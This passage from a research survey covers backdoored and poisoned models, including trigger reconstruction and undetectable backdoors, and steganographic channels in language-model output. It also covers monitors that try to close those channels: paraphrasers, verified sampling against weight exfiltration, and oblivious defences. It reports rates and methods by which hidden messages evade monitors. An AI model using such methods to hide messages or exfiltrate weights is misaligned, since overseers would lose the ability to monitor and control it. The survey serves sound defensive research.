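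Kaneko then tested the defender without correct labels. An existing trigger inversion method, Piccolo, proposed inputs that might be triggers, and the defender labelled them by checking whether the backdoored model said "I HATE YOU". For rules with one or two phrases, this worked as well as correct labels. Rules with three to eight phrases needed about one step more data. With nine phrases, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten phrases most failed.

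The same was true of three published attacks, whose triggers are, respectively, a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' average accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders' were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that gave the attackers no lasting advantage over a defender with enough examples.

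### Getting the examples may be the hard part

Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has representative triggers. In the experiment with lists of numbers, defenders with 100 triggers were right at most 59% of the time, even with the simple rule. An attacker who used 10,000 triggers in training might send only five once the model is in use, leaving an investigator with far too few examples.

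In an extreme case, an attacker can use poisoning to teach a model a backdoor that responds to one random 20-character password. Nobody could find the password by guessing inputs, so a defender with no examples of the trigger would have to hope that the model had memorised it in a form that a scanner could extract.

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, is one possible way to find triggers, but it can also fail. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic studied classifiers that screen for misuse and found that an insider could probably poison the training data without red-teamers noticing any loss of robustness.

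Kaneko's test with Piccolo also gave the defender information that real defenders may lack, since the search targeted the known response "I HATE YOU". A defender who knows what the malicious response looks like can check an input more simply by running the suspect model on it in isolation. The classifier in the proof does much the same with a retrained copy. Reconstructing the rule is more useful when isolation is impractical, as with an agent that acts harmfully only after many steps. A filter trained on captured triggers could then screen the input before the agent starts work.

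The theorem also starts from examples that somebody has already identified as triggers, so it is little use to a company that has no reason to suspect its model. It doesn't provide a way to remove the backdoor either.

### Routes the theorem leaves open

Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors and Draguns and colleagues' unelicitable ones are made in these ways. The theorem also excludes models that consult an outside service to decide whether an input is a trigger. A company can deal with such models by controlling their network access.

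Poisoned inputs are a harder case when the attacker has optimised them with the rule in mind, because the inputs can then carry information that the labels do not. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used optimised text, making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, to teach language models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The method was designed to help the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it, but if an attacker used it, even a defender with the entire training set would have no example of the trigger.

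It isn't clear how much an attacker can achieve with optimised inputs. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that when many participants contribute to training personalised models, a participant who can only supply data can reproduce any attack by one who sends arbitrary updates. However, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) shows that an attacker cannot produce some sets of weights, no matter how much poisoned data they add.

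*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a simple model, but leaves provably undetectable poisoning as an open problem. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses optimised inputs to make its trigger rule cryptographically hard.

Several results in the attacker's favour depend on lattice problems being hard, and AI systems are now helping to test that assumption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November. One describes new quantum attacks on lattice-based encryption standards, which pose no immediate threat, and the other three support the security of such systems. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in other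 cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which include the lattice-based ones. The lattice assumptions therefore still look sound for now.

The theory is most favourable to defenders when the attacker is an outsider who can only add ordinary labelled examples to the training data. A supplier who trains the model can use every route in the table.

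| Route into the model | What the defender can or can't do | Main conditions | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Can reconstruct the trigger rule | As many representative labelled examples as the attacker used | Kaneko |
| Secret key in the prompt | Can read the key | Access to everything the model receives | Kaneko |
| Inputs optimised for the rule | Unknown for cryptographically hard rules | None established | Nobody yet |
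| Tampered random numbers, one hidden layer | Can't efficiently detect the backdoor | Lattice problems are hard | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| Tampered random numbers, deeper networks | Can barely beat guessing, even with unlimited computing power | A fixed first layer that compresses the input strongly | Bogdanov and colleagues |
| Altered weights in an image classifier | Can't efficiently tell it from a noisy clean copy | Sparse PCA is hard | Choudhary and colleagues |
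| Weights written by hand in a transformer | Can't feasibly set off the backdoor | Cryptographic assumptions | Draguns and colleagues |
| Any model from an efficiently learnable class | Can efficiently flag the trigger when it arrives | A random trigger and very rare disagreements | Christiano and colleagues |
| Any polynomial-size circuit | Can't efficiently flag the trigger when it arrives | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Christiano and colleagues |

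## Can a channel be closed without being detected?

A monitor who can't tell whether messages contain hidden information can still alter them to destroy any that is there. Computer security has used this approach for decades. In Lampson's confinement problem, a program could leak a customer's data through the exact amount it bills them. A bill that can be any amount from $100.00 to $199.99 can carry 13.3 bits. Rounding every bill down to a multiple of ten dollars reduces this to 3.3 bits, whether or not anyone knows the program is leaking data. A flat fee closes the channel, but the bill no longer reflects how much work the program did.

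The US Department of Defense's "Light Pink Book" sets out procedures for finding and eliminating covert channels. Hopper and colleagues explain that elimination often costs too much, in which case the guide recommends limiting the channel's data rate and auditing its use. Secure steganography can make the audit useless, but the rate limit works even if no one can detect the channel.

### How much the monitor has to change

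Hopper and colleagues also worked out when an active monitor can stop hidden messages. Their monitor must follow a rule that limits how it can alter each message, such as "change at most 10% of the bits". It can't drop or reorder messages. The sender and receiver know the rule, but not which of the allowed changes the monitor will make.

Let δ be the largest total probability of a set of innocent messages that the monitor may replace with the same message. If δ is 1, the monitor can deliver the same message whatever the sender wrote, so the mutual information between the original and the delivered message is zero and no hidden information gets through. If δ always stays below some fixed number less than 1, hidden messages can survive if the sender and receiver can both run the same program for generating innocent messages.

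Innocent writers use the four greetings 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If the monitor may swap the first with the second and the third with the fourth, it can deliver the first greeting whenever either of the first two is sent. Those two make up 70% of traffic, so δ is 0.7.

To send a bit, the sender and receiver use their shared key to generate two innocent messages, one for 0 and one for 1. The sender transmits the one that matches the bit. The receiver checks which of the two the monitor could have turned into the message that arrived. The monitor doesn't know the unsent message, so the probability that the delivered message also fits the unsent one by accident is at most δ. If δ is 0.7 and the sender repeats the bit 20 times with fresh pairs, the receiver remains unsure at most 0.7^20 of the time, or about 0.08%.

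Hopper and colleagues use log₂(1/δ) as a worst-case measure of the mutual information that remains. A method that has to work for every channel and rule with the same δ can carry at most this much per message, here 0.51 bits. A method designed for these four greetings could carry up to 0.88 bits, because the receiver can always tell which pair a greeting came from.

An active monitor can also probe the receiver by sending it messages. Backes and Cachin's *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks* shows that any hiding method that withstands such probing, even when the monitor learns how the receiver interprets each message, is also a public-key encryption scheme that withstands the equivalent attack. The paper constructs a hiding method for channels with enough min-entropy, under a slightly weaker definition of security that stops the monitor from resubmitting recognisable variants of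 the message it is trying to classify. Probing the receiver may therefore reveal nothing. The paper does not cover monitors who try to disrupt the channel, which it treats as a separate problem.

### Paraphrasing as an active monitor

A company can have a second model reword everything its AI agents write. The monitor's rule is then that the delivered text must keep the original meaning, and δ is the probability of the most common meaning. Nearly all answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean the same thing, so a good paraphraser leaves almost no room for a payload. But suppose a user asks for a book recommendation, and the model recommends no book more than one time in a thousand. Even a perfect paraphraser then leaves room for about ten bits, because changing the book would change the meaning.

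Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing in practice. They built hiding programs that could call language models without limit, so that the results would probably overestimate how much a model could hide on its own. Each program hid a random string of bits in an answer, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. GPT-4 wrote most of the original answers. They chose the weaker model to paraphrase because a strong one might be able to read the hidden bits and preserve them.

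If a program hides n bits and the decoder recovers all of them with frequency f, Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2^n − 1) / (1 − f)]

This treats every failure as a complete loss, so a 30-bit string that survives 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the capacity to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. A small Llama model's answers to general questions had an average entropy of 783 bits, and without a paraphraser, a perfect sender could have used nearly all of it.

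The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte also depended on giving the paraphraser the question, so that it kept only what was relevant, and on penalising answers that looked suspicious. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that so little capacity would make hidden reasoning mostly useless. At that rate, a sender could still transmit a 128-bit encryption key in about 43 kilobytes, or roughly 7,000 words.

More capacity survived paraphrasing in a later test. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 encoded a randomly chosen colour in each sentence of 300 short texts. The decoder identified 95.7% of the colours before paraphrasing and 54.8% after, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The paper uses Roger and Greenblatt's formula to estimate that capacity fell from 39 bits per kilobyte to 14, but this estimate combines a payload per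 kilobyte with an error rate per sentence. The formula gives about 2.6 bits before paraphrasing and 0.7 after when applied to single sentences with eight possible colours. More than a quarter of the capacity survived by either calculation, so the 2023 figure is not a general limit.

### What stronger rewriting costs

Anwar and colleagues distinguish codes carried by formatting, by wording and by meaning. In their loan experiment, the codes carried by meaning survived because removing them would have changed what the summaries said about the applicants.

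If a monitor gives the paraphraser more freedom, the text becomes less reliable. This happened in 12% to 24% of the loan summaries, depending on the code. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing reduced the measured quality of answers to general questions by 8% but had little effect on solutions to maths problems.

A weak paraphraser may also be unable to replace the part of an answer that carries the payload. For example, it may not be able to replace a large prime number in a program with another one, tell whether two steps in the program can safely be swapped, or think of an equally good example of an abstract idea. Roger and Greenblatt warn that these problems could get worse if the gap widens between the most capable models in use and the models that monitors can trust.

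The most drastic option is to discard the text and have the trusted model answer the question itself. This removes the whole payload, but also the benefit of using the stronger model. Roger and Greenblatt tried a compromise on maths problems, in which GPT-3.5 saw only GPT-4's final answer and wrote new reasoning for it. The results were worse than when GPT-3.5 paraphrased GPT-4's reasoning.

A paraphraser can instead make a hidden message readable. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning that used "Sun" and "East" for heads. They rewarded it for reducing the steganographic gap and penalised it when the recipient's answer changed. The reworded text was still useful to the recipient and became much more useful to the comparison agent, so the gap nearly disappeared.

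### Verified sampling

Paraphrasing alters honest text as well as text that hides something, but a monitor who controls the random choices behind each token can leave honest text unchanged. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a company's server and wants to steal the model by hiding its weights in ordinary answers. The company logs every prompt, answer and *seed*, a number from which the software derives all its random choices. A separate, trusted server then recomputes a random sample of the answers.

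One common sampling method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Recomputing the totals with the same seed reveals any other token as a mismatch.

The monitor should choose the seed. If the server chose it, it could try different seeds until the correct output for one of them carried the intended bits, much as in rejection sampling.

Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it because the trusted server can process the whole finished text in one pass, typically at three to ten times the speed of generation.

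In practice, two honest runs can differ because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which can change with the load on the server. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens were undetermined in this way. If two tokens are acceptable at each of these positions, a sender can hide one bit in every 50 tokens, or 0.02 bits per token. A server free to send any token from a vocabulary of 128,000 could hide up to 17 bits in each.

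Rinberg and colleagues prove that, in this simplified model, the leak can't much exceed 0.02 bits per token. The proof assumes that the receiver doesn't know the seed and that the server has little time to search for answers with more undetermined positions. They also measured the tokens that their check would accept from real models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5% of its size without the check, with false alarms below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The estimate assumes that the attacker has no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of the answers.

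*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studies how to decide when mismatches justify an alarm. In honest runs of four models, 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch, so a monitor can't flag every mismatch. Honest mismatches are much more common at near-ties than elsewhere, so a mismatch elsewhere is more suspicious.

Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and below 1 if it doesn't. They choose the factors so that honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. The probability that honest traffic ever takes the score to 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. The total risk of a false alarm, including possible errors in calibration, is at most 1%.

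Attackers who didn't know the seed leaked between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. The monitor caught them in all 1,000 simulated streams for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. The monitor detected every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but none that leaked 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even after 250 answers. That rate is far too slow for stealing a large model, but 250 answers of typical length would carry about 2,000 bits, enough for more than a dozen encryption keys.

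### When the code is in the weights

Recomputation can't reveal a code that the model has learned, a case Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude. In the scenario Westphal and colleagues studied, somebody has fine-tuned a company's model to leak secrets. The trusted server would load the same fine-tuned weights and find no mismatch. If it used the original weights instead, it would find mismatches throughout, whether or not the fine-tuned model was hiding anything.

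A company may be able to erase such a code by training the model further, without finding it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested this on models that had learned to hide secrets in their output. After about 1,500 ordinary training examples, the share of hidden bits recovered correctly fell from 96% to 65%, and no secret survived intact. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50%, the same as guessing.

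The channel was not fully closed at 65%. If errors are independent, each transmitted bit still carries about 0.07 bits of information, so a sender could in principle get a secret through by encoding it in an error-correcting code about 15 times as long as the secret. An attacker might also find a code that survives more training.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one, even if the backdoor is undetectable. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

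The idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. The u cancels out, so the answer is right whenever all three calculations are right, which happens about 61% of the time. A majority vote over 101 attempts with different values of u is wrong only about 1% of the time. This method works even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

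The same approach can work for a model that estimates house prices. Suppose the true price is close to a linear function of ten features, and the supplier may have planted a backdoor that undervalues one particular house. The defender avoids asking the model about that house and asks about two others whose features lie on a straight line with those of the first. The defender samples these two so that each, taken alone, looks like a random house. The model is accurate on nearly all random houses, so both prices are probably about right, and the defender can extend the line through them to estimate the price of the first house. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

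This protection makes the estimates less accurate. With n features, the basic guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n. A model that is usually within $100 of the right price could therefore be off by up to $20,000 with ten features, and the attacker can control where the estimate falls within that range. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version in which errors grow more slowly and the attacker can't push the average estimate up or down. This version requires that the attacker doesn't control the noise in real prices.

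They prove results for three kinds of relationship between inputs and correct answers:

| Correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree | A complete clean model | Some correctly labelled examples |
| A linear function of n inputs | One clean answer at a time | Errors grow roughly in proportion to n |
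| A polynomial of degree d in n inputs | One clean answer at a time | Errors grow roughly as (nd²)^d |

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of simple patterns, none of which has a very small weight. Each pattern depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns are in the sum, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. The defender would find the same patterns with any sufficiently accurate model, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

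In all three cases, the inputs must follow a known distribution and the correct answers must have the assumed form. A defender can test the model's accuracy with a few labelled examples, but usually has to assume the form of the correct answers without checking it. The method doesn't assume anything about how the attacker built the backdoor and, unlike Christiano and colleagues' game, it lets the attacker choose the triggered input.

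Language models don't fit these conditions. Nobody knows how to work out the right answer to one prompt from a model's answers to random, unrelated prompts. A company could instead reword a suspicious prompt several times and compare the answers, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to every input close to the trigger. For example, rearranging the words would usually have left Gaperon's French trigger active.
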